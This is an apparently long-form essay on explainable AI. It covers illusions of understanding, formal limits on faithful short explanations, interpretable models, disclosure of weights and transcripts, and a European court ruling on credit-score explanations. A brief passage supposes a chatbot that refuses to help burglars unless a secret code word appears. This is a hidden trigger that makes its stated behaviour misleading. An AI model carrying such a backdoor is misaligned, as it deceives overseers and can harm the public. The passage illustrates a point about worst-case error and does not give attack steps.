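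An explanation can feel clear without giving people understanding. A person who understands something sees how its parts connect, and can classify new cases, make predictions and explain it to others. These abilities come with pleasant feelings, including the "a-ha" moment and a sense of ease afterwards. If somebody can produce the feelings without the abilities, the audience will stop inquiring before it finds the flaws in the explanation. Nguyen thinks a manipulator has two advantages. The false sense of understanding only has to last until people stop inquiring, and the manipulator can make the explanation as neat as he likes because it doesn't have to be right.

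The strongest evidence Nguyen cites concerns ease of processing. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font. One analysis he cites concludes that relying on ease works well where true statements outnumber false ones. Nguyen presents the broader claim about the full feeling of understanding as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, goes further and argues that in some cases the experience of clarity can causally compel belief.

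People can be misled without anyone intending it. Nguyen's second case is bureaucratic numbers, such as the Human Development Index, which sums up a country's quality of life in one score. Institutions often adopt such measures for good administrative reasons, but a single number can feel clearer than the facts behind it justify. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) describes a related effect in a study of how people interpret a robot's explanations. Participants without AI training took the numbers as a sign of intelligence even when they could not understand them. Those with AI training also read too much into numbers whose meaning was unclear.

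The philosopher J.D. Trout recommends that scientists largely ignore the feeling of understanding and check whether their models predict well. Nguyen replies that this may suit a scientific community working over generations, but that people making everyday decisions cannot test everything. Both points seem right. Patients can hardly test every explanation they receive, but someone who writes explanations for thousands of patients can test them on a few dozen first.

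### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday objects, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiment, by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

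One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that somebody who asks "how does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Another possible cause, mentioned in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

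Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who were given explanations of an AI model. They showed non-technical people SHAP explanations of individual predictions, laid out like a spreadsheet, and observed how they used these to form a picture of the whole model. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and another 107 took part online. Participants became less confident in their understanding when the researchers examined it.

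Lower ratings do not always mean less understanding. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after reading explanations, but said in conversation that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a higher standard. Ratings can therefore be too low as well as too high, which is another reason to test what people can do.

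Explanations can also mislead readers about what a system can do. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested a system that answers questions about pictures. In one condition the system worked from grey images, so it had no colour information. People who saw its explanations rated all its abilities higher, including colour, even though its answers were wrong. The experimenters had expected the explanations to expose the limitation and lower people's opinion of its colour ability.

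### Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026

The older evidence was mixed even on the first ability, prediction. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one study in which counterfactuals and lists of important features improved people's measured understanding. In another, LIME on tabular data was the only method tested that made a difference.

Two experiments measure this kind of understanding carefully. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asks people to predict a model's classification and hides that classification during the test, so they must work it out from the explanation. It reports ratings of felt understanding separately, and notes that prediction is one of several abilities that make up understanding. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) adds a second task, close to Weld's "what if" test, in which participants have to change an attribute of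 a case so that the AI's prediction changes.

*Rules or Weights?* had 340 participants, but it excluded another 300, nearly half of those recruited, because they failed a simple comprehension check before the experiment. The check followed a tutorial and asked about the interface and the two types of explanation, rules and weights. Some of those excluded were probably careless, but the results come only from people who could already read the explanations. A company that shows the same explanations to the public will also reach people who would fail the check.

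Recent work also addresses readers who infer more than an explanation tells them, as Kulesza's participants did. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose giving readers a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. If the lender tells a 24-year-old only that the model rejected her because of her age, she may conclude that it will approve her at 25 whatever she earns. A second statement about the income threshold would correct this. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tries conversational guidance instead. It tested 316 people on explanations of credit decisions and measured how accurately they understood the explanations and how easy they found them.

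Other recent studies still measure only how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts explaining various models, with or without text from a language model. The text raised their average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Chromik's results are a good reason not to treat such ratings as evidence that readers could do more with the charts.

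The newer experiments confirm that readers infer more than an explanation contains, and they improve on the older measurements of prediction. Their main measures do not include whether readers catch a model's mistakes, so they neither confirm nor correct the most surprising finding of the New York flats study.

### Scoring what readers conclude

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) proposes a way to score the general conclusions that people draw from explanations of single cases. Suppose a reader sees that SHAP gives the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 in a favourable film review. She may conclude that the model gives high importance to very positive words. EXSUM turns this into the precise rule that every word more positive than "memorable" has a SHAP score between 0.48 and 1. It then calculates three numbers. Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to. Validity is how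 often the rule is right about those words. Sharpness is high when few words in general would have scores inside the predicted range.

This rule has a coverage of 1.6%, a sharpness of 99.8% and a validity of only 3.1%, so it is precise but nearly always wrong. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4% but lowers sharpness to 28.6%, and the reader learns little more than that positive words rarely count against a film. An equally natural belief, that the model ignores common words such as "for", is right only 64% of the time.

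EXSUM shows how badly a sensible reader can go wrong by generalising from one honest explanation. But it only scores rules, and researchers still have to find out which rules real readers form. Its rules also predict SHAP scores rather than the model's outputs, so a reader could have a valid rule and still misunderstand the model if SHAP is unfaithful to it.

Rossberg and colleagues measure how understandable individual features are with their Feature Understandability Scale. People answer eight or nine questions about each feature, covering whether they understand it, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. The feature's score is the average answer on a five-point scale. They collected scores for two datasets, one about customers who leave a telephone company and one about physical signs of smoking. For each dataset, they picked the ten features most useful for prediction and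 built a model from the five that people found most understandable. They report that classification performance remained high and that the resulting explanations look more understandable at face value.

The explanations have not yet been tested on users, and the participants were a convenience sample rather than the people who would receive the explanations. A bigger problem is that the scale relies on people's own assessment of what they understand, which the illusion of explanatory depth distorts. An applicant could give "income" the top rating without knowing whether the lender means income before or after tax.

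## Whether a simpler explanation must be less faithful

The lender could make its explanation exact by adding an age condition, and the longer sentence was still easy to read. Several writers doubt that anyone could do the same for a large model. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects explanation to become harder, and perhaps intractable, as models grow. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a "deep-superficial paradox", in which deep explanations are faithful but overload their users, while superficial ones, such as a bar chart of important features, are easy to follow but do not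 accurately reflect the system's inner workings.

The argument behind these worries is short:

1. The model is complex, so even the shortest exact description of it is very long.
2. People can understand only short explanations.
3. A description shorter than the shortest exact one must differ from the model on at least one input.
4. Therefore any explanation that people can understand is false of the model somewhere.

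The conclusion follows, provided that "short" and "long" keep the same meanings throughout the argument. Its significance also depends on how much "somewhere" covers, which could be one unusual input or half of all inputs.

### Complexity as the length of a program

Kolmogorov complexity makes the argument exact. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*) of a model *f* is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as *f* on every input. The length of a text can be a poor guide to its complexity. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the digits "01" repeated a million times, which would fill a thick book, though a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips is half as long, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it.

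An explanation *g* can then be any function that a program can compute, with complexity *K*(*g*). If *E*(*f*, *g*) is the explanation's error, two quantities describe what is possible:

ε<sub>*f*</sub>(*k*) = the least error *E*(*f*, *g*) of any explanation with *K*(*g*) ≤ *k*

κ<sub>*f*</sub>(δ) = the least complexity *K*(*g*) of any explanation with *E*(*f*, *g*) ≤ δ

These two functions describe the same relationship, since ε<sub>*f*</sub>(*k*) ≤ δ exactly when *k* ≥ κ<sub>*f*</sub>(δ). If we count conditions instead of bits, the least error for the lender's model is 5% with one condition and zero with two, assuming no other one-condition rule does better. So an explanation needs one condition if a 5% error is acceptable, and two if the error must be smaller.

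A shorter description must differ somewhere from the original, a claim now proved as the complexity gap theorem. If *K*(*g*) is less than *K*(*f*), then *g* and *f* give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. That program would then be shorter than the shortest program for *f*, which is a contradiction.

The theorem holds for every computable function, including the lender's, so it can't tell anyone much about AI in particular. The more important question is whether *K*(*f*) is large for the models people use, and counting gives some reason to think it is. Suppose a model answers yes or no on the basis of 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, ways to answer them, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible models. A page of 2,000 characters holds about 14,000 bits, which allows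 fewer than 2<sup>14,001</sup> different explanations of a page or less. Almost all the possible models therefore have no exact one-page explanation.

But trained models are not a random sample of possible models. Training works only when the data contain regularities, and regularities make a short description possible. A network with billions of weights that had learned to add two numbers without error would still have a very low *K*. No general procedure computes *K*, so although finding a short program for a model shows that its *K* is low, failing to find one doesn't show that it is high.

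### One wrong input or many

How bad the gap is depends on the choice of *E*. Worst-case error is the largest difference between explanation and model on any input. For a model that only approves or rejects, this is 1 if the explanation is wrong about even one case. Every explanation with a complexity below *K*(*f*) therefore has the maximum worst-case error, even if it is wrong about only one applicant in a billion. The gap can also be trivial when outputs are numerical. If a model multiplies income by 0.4000000137, an explanation that rounds this to 0.4 is wrong for every applicant with an income, but the error is too small to matter.

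Average error over the inputs that actually occur is closer to what most readers care about, and it can be zero even when the explanation is simpler than the model. For example, a model might output 0 for every input that ever occurs and a patternless answer for each of the others. Its *K* is very large, yet the explanation "always 0" has an average error of zero. Measuring the model's complexity only on inputs that occur would rule out such cases, but this complexity may be far lower than *K*(*f*), so the premise that the model is complex would need a new defence. If every input has some chance of occurring, a simpler explanation has an average error above zero, but the error may be tiny if the inputs it gets wrong are very unlikely.

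Worst-case error still matters when someone else chooses the inputs. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help burglars unless the request contains a certain code word. The explanation "It refuses to help burglars" could have almost no average error before the code word leaks and a large average error afterwards.

The same mathematics limits what regulators can require. If a law limits explanations to *k* bits and their error to δ, and *k* is less than κ<sub>*f*</sub>(δ), no company can comply for model *f*. A law that requires a "full" explanation with no tolerance for error cannot be satisfied whenever the model is complex enough. But the gap theorem does not prove that no set of rules can combine unrestricted capability, explanations people can read and negligible error, because it shows only that the error is above zero. Proving that would also require showing that κ<sub>*f*</sub>(δ) is too large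 for human readers at an error δ that would matter.

### Near one case and everywhere

A local explanation has to match the model only near one input, so for a given complexity, its smallest achievable worst-case error is never larger than that of an explanation covering all inputs.

Explaining a model's scores for all applicants can take far more detail than explaining them for applicants similar to one person. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 1 on ten features, each also scaled from 0 to 1, and that two applicants' scores never differ by more than the distance between the applicants. If the explanation may be off by 0.1, one applicant's score is enough to describe everybody within 0.1 of her. To cover all possible applicants, one could divide the range of each feature into equal slices and give one score for each resulting box. Ten features need 16 slices each, which makes 16<sup>10</sup>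 boxes, or about 1.1 trillion. Two features would need only 64 boxes.

The trillion figure is for one method, and some models can be explained with far less. For example, a model that averages the ten features meets the same limit on how fast its score can change, yet one line describes it exactly. Real applicants may also vary in far fewer than ten independent ways. If so, most of the boxes are empty and an explanation can leave them out.

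*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for explaining models piece by piece. A recurring theme of the survey is that complex models often decompose into simpler components, each for a specific context. The survey also shows how one statistical model fitted to several equally large groups can describe an average case that matches none of them. It discusses models of populations, not explanations, but a global surrogate can fail in the same way.

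However, a local explanation is short partly because it covers so little. An explanation of one applicant's score applies only to people like her, and collecting such explanations for every kind of applicant would amount to rebuilding the long explanation of the whole model.

### A limit for models that write

A chatbot picks at random among likely words, so an exact explanation of it has to reproduce probabilities as well as outputs. Suzuki and Wang prove that if such a model performs well on a complex task, no explanation of it can be both readable and completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use its text to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision.

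For a question *x*, a correct answer *y* and an exact explanation *e* of how the model responds to *x*, Suzuki and Wang show that

−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*.

*Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so the first term is small when the model performs well. |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, and *L* is the maximum number of bits per character. *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the question.

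This is because an exact explanation lets anyone calculate the model's probabilities, after which −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) further bits are enough to pick out the answer *y*. (An answer with a probability of one quarter takes two bits.) The explanation and those bits together form a program for *y*, so, apart from a small overhead, they can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

Suppose *x* asks for a stranger's ten-digit phone number and the model always gets it right. The first term is then zero. A random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to write down, so the explanation must contain roughly 33 bits, which in effect means it must include the number itself.

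For a single question this limit is weak, because *C*(*y*|*x*) is never much longer than the answer, and people can read an explanation as long as an answer. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to the whole model by noting that a global explanation must be at least as long as the local one for any question, up to a constant. The limit becomes much stronger when we treat a million questions as one *x* and their million answers as one *y*. An exact explanation of a model that has memorised a million unrelated phone numbers then needs at least 33 million bits, or about 4.7 million characters. Large language models contain a lot of arbitrary detail like this, so it seems safe to conclude that nobody could read an exact explanation of one from beginning to end.

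Explaining the mechanism instead of the outputs would not help either. Suzuki and Wang point out that the same inequality applies if we count the values of a model's internal states as part of its output.

They conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This incompleteness may be quite tolerable. In the phone number example, a customer who wants to know whether the chatbot invents numbers for people it has no record of doesn't need the directory. Suzuki and Wang leave to future work the more useful question of how much faithfulness a reader must give up for a given reduction in length.

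### Short explanations that nobody can use, and long ones that people can

The theorems measure an explanation's length in bits, but the premise that people can understand only short explanations relies on a human sense of "short". Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant if the digit of π at the position given by her income is even. That one sentence describes the model completely, but without a computer, no reader could use it to predict a decision or tell an applicant whether a pay rise would help.

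Suzuki and Wang allow for such cases because they treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for readability. It is doubtful that shortness is even necessary. They hold that an excessively long explanation is unreadable whatever it contains, and that a long but regular one would have a short equivalent, which their theorem rules out. But a telephone directory is long and irregular, and people can use it because they need only one entry at a time. Weld cites a similar observation by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, that the effort of working through a decision tree may grow only with the logarithm of its size. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves takes ten questions for any one case, and a tree with a million leaves takes about twenty. An applicant who follows her own path through the tree gets a short, exact account of the decision about her from a very long model, but no overview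 of how it treats other people.

Program length also doesn't account for what the reader already knows. The explanation "It recalls the numbers in last year's directory" is enough for somebody who has the directory. A chess player who is told that a position is illegal if the Black king is already in check knows nearly everything in the full tree that Bohanec and Bratko pruned. An explanation can therefore be much more faithful than its length suggests, but only for readers with the right background.

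An explanation also doesn't have to describe the whole model. Suppose a rejected applicant asks what would have changed the decision and learns that the model would have approved her if she had earned another 3,000 a year. This answer describes the model's output for only two inputs. The gap theorem does not apply to it, because the theorem compares functions that give an output for every input. The answer is true but incomplete, so the argument should conclude that an intelligible explanation is either false of the model somewhere or leaves something out.

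Weld notes that the hard part is then choosing what to leave out. He reports that psychologists have found several kinds of detail that can take priority, including necessary causes over sufficient ones, recent causes over distant ones, anything abnormal, and whatever separates the actual event from the alternative the questioner had in mind. To ease the tension between concision and accuracy, Weld proposes making explanations interactive, so that users can ask for more detail until they are satisfied. Each reply can then be short even if the whole conversation would be long. But users must decide when to stop, and Nguyen's account of clarity is a reason to think that many will stop too early.

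### How steep the curve is

Since some loss is unavoidable for complex models, it is more useful to ask how much faithfulness each extra line of explanation adds. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing messages, is a good analogy. When a phone shrinks a photograph, it discards detail to save space, and the theory gives the smallest loss possible for a given file size.

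Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, define the rate-distortion function as

*R*(*D*) = the least *I*(*X*; *Z*) for which the average of *d*(*X*, *Z*) is at most *D*.

*X* is the original and *Z* the compressed version. The distortion *d*(*X*, *Z*) is the loss from using *Z* in place of *X*, and *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the number of bits *Z* retains about *X*. The rate-distortion curve never rises as the permitted distortion increases, and it is convex, so each further bit reduces the distortion by no more than the bit before it. Arumugam and colleagues apply the theory to decision makers with limited capacity rather than to explanations, but κ<sub>*f*</sub>(δ) is the corresponding curve for a single model.

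Suppose a lender once flipped a fair coin for each of 1,000 applicants and has kept to the results ever since. An explanation that may get a fraction *D* of these decisions wrong, where *D* is at most one half, needs on average at least *R*(*D*) = 1 + *D* log *D* + (1 − *D*) log(1 − *D*) bits per decision, with logarithms to base 2.

| Share of decisions the explanation gets wrong | Bits needed for 1,000 coin-flip decisions |
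|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | about 919 |
| 5% | about 714 |
| 10% | about 531 |
| 25% | about 189 |
| 50% | 0 |

A clerk who wrote down half the decisions and guessed the rest would also get about a quarter wrong, but would need 500 bits instead of the 189 the best method needs. Even the best method needs many bits. If the model with 20 yes-or-no questions had random answers, a one-page explanation would get at least 43% of them wrong, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

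The curve for the chess example is very different. A tree with four or five leaves captured nearly all of what the full tree did, so a reader who could do without the remaining exceptions lost very little.

A single model's curve can also fall suddenly instead of levelling off. Suppose a model approves an application if an odd number of its three boxes are ticked, and all combinations of ticks are equally common. Any rule based on only one or two of the boxes is right half the time, but a rule based on all three can always be right. Someone who went from one box to two and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't be explained.

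The curve depends on the measure of distortion as well as on the model. Arumugam and colleagues discuss a measure that compares two accounts of the world only by how well they predict the value of each possible action. With this measure, an agent need not learn details that never affect its choices. The writer of an explanation can likewise count only the errors that matter to the reader. On such a measure, the five-leaf chess tree would have zero distortion for the player who cared only about blocked attacks.

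### Models that need no separate explanation

A surrogate will give some people a false account of a model unless it matches the model everywhere, in which case it could replace the model. Rudin proposes building models that people can read directly instead of using surrogates. Grote and Buchholz quote her definition of an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to somebody or respects what is known about the structure of the field. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation is perfectly faithful, and any loss from making the model simpler is in its accuracy.

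Whether there is a trade-off depends on the task. Grote and Buchholz argue that a genuine trade-off requires two incompatible aims and a hard choice, in which each option is better in some respect. If a simple model predicts as well as an opaque one, the choice is easy. There is reason to expect this for many tables of data about people, because many different models usually fit a limited and noisy set of records about equally well, and one of them may be simple. If the answer is only a yes or a no, *C*(*y*|*x*) is close to zero, so Suzuki and Wang's inequality does not require a long explanation.

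The pneumonia model that Weld describes is the best evidence here. It belongs to a class with the formula

*y* = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>),

in which each *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> is a heatmap for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The curve for age shows a low, steady risk for patients under 20 and a rapid rise after 67. There is a sudden jump at 86 and, more surprisingly, a drop after 100. Weld suggests that doctors may treat patients less aggressively in their late eighties and more aggressively once they reach 100. A short surrogate could easily have smoothed out both oddities. In this model a doctor can see them, and knows that they are part of how it calculates the risk.

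The model can also be easier to repair. Besides setting the asthma term to zero, Weld suggests adding a feature that records whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. After retraining, the model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

This is good evidence for problems like predicting deaths from pneumonia, but it may not apply much more widely. The models Weld describes choose between two outcomes. Developers could train a separate model for each of several diagnoses, but he says it was unknown whether the result would stay readable. Grote and Buchholz note that the debate has mostly concerned predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend, so success with those predictions doesn't show what is possible with pictures or text. Perfect fidelity also doesn't guarantee intelligibility, since people had trouble with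 the eight-feature model of flat prices even though it was fully visible to them.

For large language models, the limit on exact explanations also applies to Rudin's alternative. An interpretable chatbot would be its own exact explanation, so it could not be short if it contained as many arbitrary facts as current chatbots do. Suzuki and Wang accept that a short program that wrote good text would remove the problem. They think no such program exists, because computers wrote text poorly before large models, but they add that no calculation can confirm this. The history gives their view some support, but it shows only that nobody found such a program. A developer could also move many of the facts into a database where people can look them up, though it is unclear how short the rest of the system could then be.

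Developers can still use Rudin's approach for the part of a system that makes the decision. A bank might use a language model to fill in a form with an applicant's income and age from her letters, and then apply the lender's two-condition rule to approve or reject her. The bank could explain exactly how the information on the form led to the decision, and the applicant could check the form against her letters.

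## Full technical disclosure and why it may explain little

A bank that decides loans by a two-condition rule can publish the rule, and an applicant who reads it knows how the bank decides. A company with a large neural network can also publish everything it has, but the result is a technical dump, which may contain weights, source code, scoring formulas or transcripts without explaining any of them. A dump doesn't oversimplify the model, but how much it explains depends on what the company publishes and who receives it.

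### What each kind of material settles

With a model's published weights and the program that runs them, outsiders can ask the model any question, repeat it as often as they like, and retrain the model if they have enough computing power. Their tests show how the model responds to the inputs they try, but not how it will respond to others. What they test may also differ from what customers use, because the company's service may run a newer version or add filters.

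Source code contains the rule for each decision if a programmer wrote that rule, as in payroll software, but in machine learning it usually doesn't. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that the code then exposes the learning method but not the decision rule derived from the data. If the lender published the code that trained its model, an applicant could see that the program adjusts weights to reduce errors on past loans, but she would find no age condition, because the model learned it from the records of past borrowers.

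A scoring formula contains the learned numbers, but one that adds points for age and address is of little use to someone who doesn't know how many points her street gets.

Transcripts of a chatbot's conversations show what happened in the recorded cases, so they can prove that it once helped a burglar but not that it never will. They also depend on what the company chose to record. *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016) gives the example of a meeting from which somebody deliberately excluded people who would normally attend. If the minutes don't mention the exclusion, later readers can't discover it. Similarly, a transcript that omits the company's hidden instructions to the chatbot may leave a reader guessing why it refused a request.

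In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2019) distinguishes three things a person might want to see: the algorithm, its realisation in code, and the way the code runs on particular hardware and data. When full transparency is impossible, Creel suggests aiming for whichever is most useful for the task. An engineer tracing a fault that appears on only one type of chip needs to see how the code runs on that chip, and publishing the algorithm would not help her.

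### From seeing to knowing

The argument for treating complete disclosure as complete transparency is that the weights and the program determine what the model does. On this view, a company that publishes both has withheld nothing about the model, and anyone who wants an answer can find it there. Whoever writes a summary chooses what to include, and a company has reasons to leave out what embarrasses it.

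Even if the disclosed material determines the answer to a question about a model, it doesn't follow that anyone can find that answer. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win, but people who know the rules perfectly still don't know whether White can.

*Seeing without knowing* argues that people sometimes wrongly equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the company's engineers had complete access to the design and code but could not say precisely where the fault lay. Outsiders with a published copy would hardly have done better. Kroll and colleagues similarly note that non-experts cannot read the source code of ordinary software, and that even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do.

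They also point out that reading a rule, however carefully, can't show whether it was used. Someone picked for a tax audit may have the full selection rule and still wonder whether an official singled her out on a whim. The rule might accurately describe a program that nobody used in her case. Publishing the records of every decision could settle her doubt, but it would expose other people's finances, and publishing the rule could help tax cheats avoid an audit.

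Kroll and colleagues propose designing systems that can prove they followed the rules. One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment. A tax office, for example, fixes its rule in advance and publishes a coded version, so that it can't later change the rule without detection. Combined with other techniques, this can let an overseer verify that the office applied the same rule to everyone, without the office revealing the whole rule. The source code alone could not give a taxpayer this assurance. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that she still doesn't learn whether the rule is a good one.

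The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that efforts to make governments' use of AI transparent now focus less on releasing source code and data, partly because open-government rules had fallen short.

### Too much to read

Even when every item in a dump is understandable, there may be too many to read. Suppose a company publishes 100,000 chatbot transcripts, and in 20 of them the chatbot helps a burglar. A person who reads one a minute needs about 42 working weeks to finish. If she reads 500 at random instead, she has about a 90% chance of missing all 20.

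Stohl and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In inadvertent opacity, the quantity of material buries the important parts without anybody intending it. In strategic opacity, an organisation that has to disclose something releases so much else that readers waste their effort on trivia. Bratich (2016), in *Occult(ing) Transparency*, sums up the second as "data dumps". The reader of the 100,000 transcripts usually can't tell which kind she has, because the material looks the same in both cases.

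Extra disclosure can also draw attention away from a better source. Stohl and colleagues cite a 2014 report by a Washington watchdog on American companies that voluntarily disclosed details of their political contributions. These disclosures differed significantly from the legally required filings and in effect obscured them.

Some of this is easy to fix. Stohl and colleagues say that access to material depends on how its owner has catalogued it, how much effort it takes, what skills people have and whether they know the material exists. A company that published the same transcripts with an index of the 20 cases would disclose hardly anything more, but a reader could check those cases in half an hour. A researcher could also write a program to search for burglaries, but she would have to think of burglary first, and the most serious problem in a dump may be one that nobody outside the company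 has thought of.

### The transparency paradox

Privacy notices raised the same difficulty before chatbots did. A website tells visitors how it collects and shares their data, and they decide whether to use it. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that neither a full notice nor a short one can make this choice an informed one. Few visitors will read a notice that sets out every flow of data with all its conditions and exceptions, let alone understand it. A notice in the style of a nutrition label is quick to read, but it leaves out details that are likely to matter, such as which business partners receive the data and what they have promised to do with it. Nissenbaum calls this the transparency paradox. Clear text and a clear view of the practice conflict "in all but rare instances", although informed consent needs both. (Stohl and colleagues use the same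 name for a different idea, that making more information visible can reduce transparency.)

Nissenbaum cites strong evidence that full privacy policies fail to inform people. Studies found that people do not read the policies, do not understand them when they do, and could not realistically read them all if they tried. It is harder to show that summaries also fail, because a summary fails a reader only if it omits something that would have changed her decision. A website could also put the summary above the full details, so that a visitor who worries about advertisers could look up that one entry.

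But this works only if somebody can describe the details accurately. Nissenbaum thought the flows of data behind online advertising were so complicated, and changed so often, that perhaps only a handful of experts could piece together a full account. She doubted that most website owners who used the advertising networks were among them. A company that trains a large neural network has a similar problem, since it can publish all the weights without being able to say what they do.

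Medicine seems to avoid the paradox, because patients often consent to surgery without understanding the details. According to Nissenbaum, the consent form has little influence on their decision. They sign because they trust the doctors' long training, the certifying boards, the professional codes and the oversight by other doctors. A simple account is enough for patients because people who understand the complicated one are checking on their behalf.

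### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns what a company must tell a person it has scored. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. European data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

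An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the decision, although the company had added nothing. CK went to court again. The court in Vienna noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed her to have very good credit, whereas the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. It appointed an expert, who said the company owed her at least

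- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different people get the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the other information was accurate.

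An invented example shows why the formula alone would not have helped CK. Suppose the score is the average of points out of 100 for age, address and sex, and the operator requires 55. CK gets 80, 20 and 50, so her score is 50. If she were told only the formula, or that the factors had equal weight, the information would be true, but she could not tell from it that her address had led to the refusal. If she also had her three values, she could work out that 35 points for address would have got her the contract.

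The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful as well as intelligible. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet these requirements, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must be intelligible because the law lets people contest a fully automated decision, and CK could not do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

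The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. CK must be able to understand which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used, and the judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data. If the Vienna court confirms that the result the company sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal, the company must also explain the difference. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's law had generally denied people access where trade secrets were at stake, and the judges held that European law does not allow such a blanket rule.

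Two weeks later the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services about how it would apply the ruling. It expected a high standard: a general description of how credit scoring works would probably not be enough, and the answer had to deal with the individual's own case. The authority said it would apply the ruling immediately and that companies could be fined for not complying. The letter is good evidence of what Austrian lenders now have to attempt, but it doesn't include an example of an answer the authority would accept.

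The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation. The ruling requires the company to explain what it actually did, but does not require that she be able to check this. She might therefore never find out if the company sent her a clear but false explanation.

### Checking the simpler accounts

The best argument for the technical dump is that a short account of a model may be wrong, and somebody has to be able to compare it with the model. The expert's list of other people's scores would have made this possible. If the company claimed to weight three factors equally, a few dozen scores with the values used to calculate them would soon show whether it did.

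Raw material also allows checks that individual explanations don't. Kroll and colleagues note that people who examine only decisions about themselves cannot discover whether a rule discriminates, because that requires comparing many people. A lender could give every rejected applicant under 25 a true and intelligible answer about her own case without any of them realising that it rejects everyone under 25.

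Such checks do not always require the weights. Craven and Shavlik's program measured fidelity by querying the network, and a company can let outsiders query a model without publishing it. But the company can then change the model between tests, limit the number of queries or block awkward ones. Downloaded weights stay the same, so a second researcher can repeat the first one's test exactly. With the weights, people who have the right tools can also examine the mechanism as well as the outputs.

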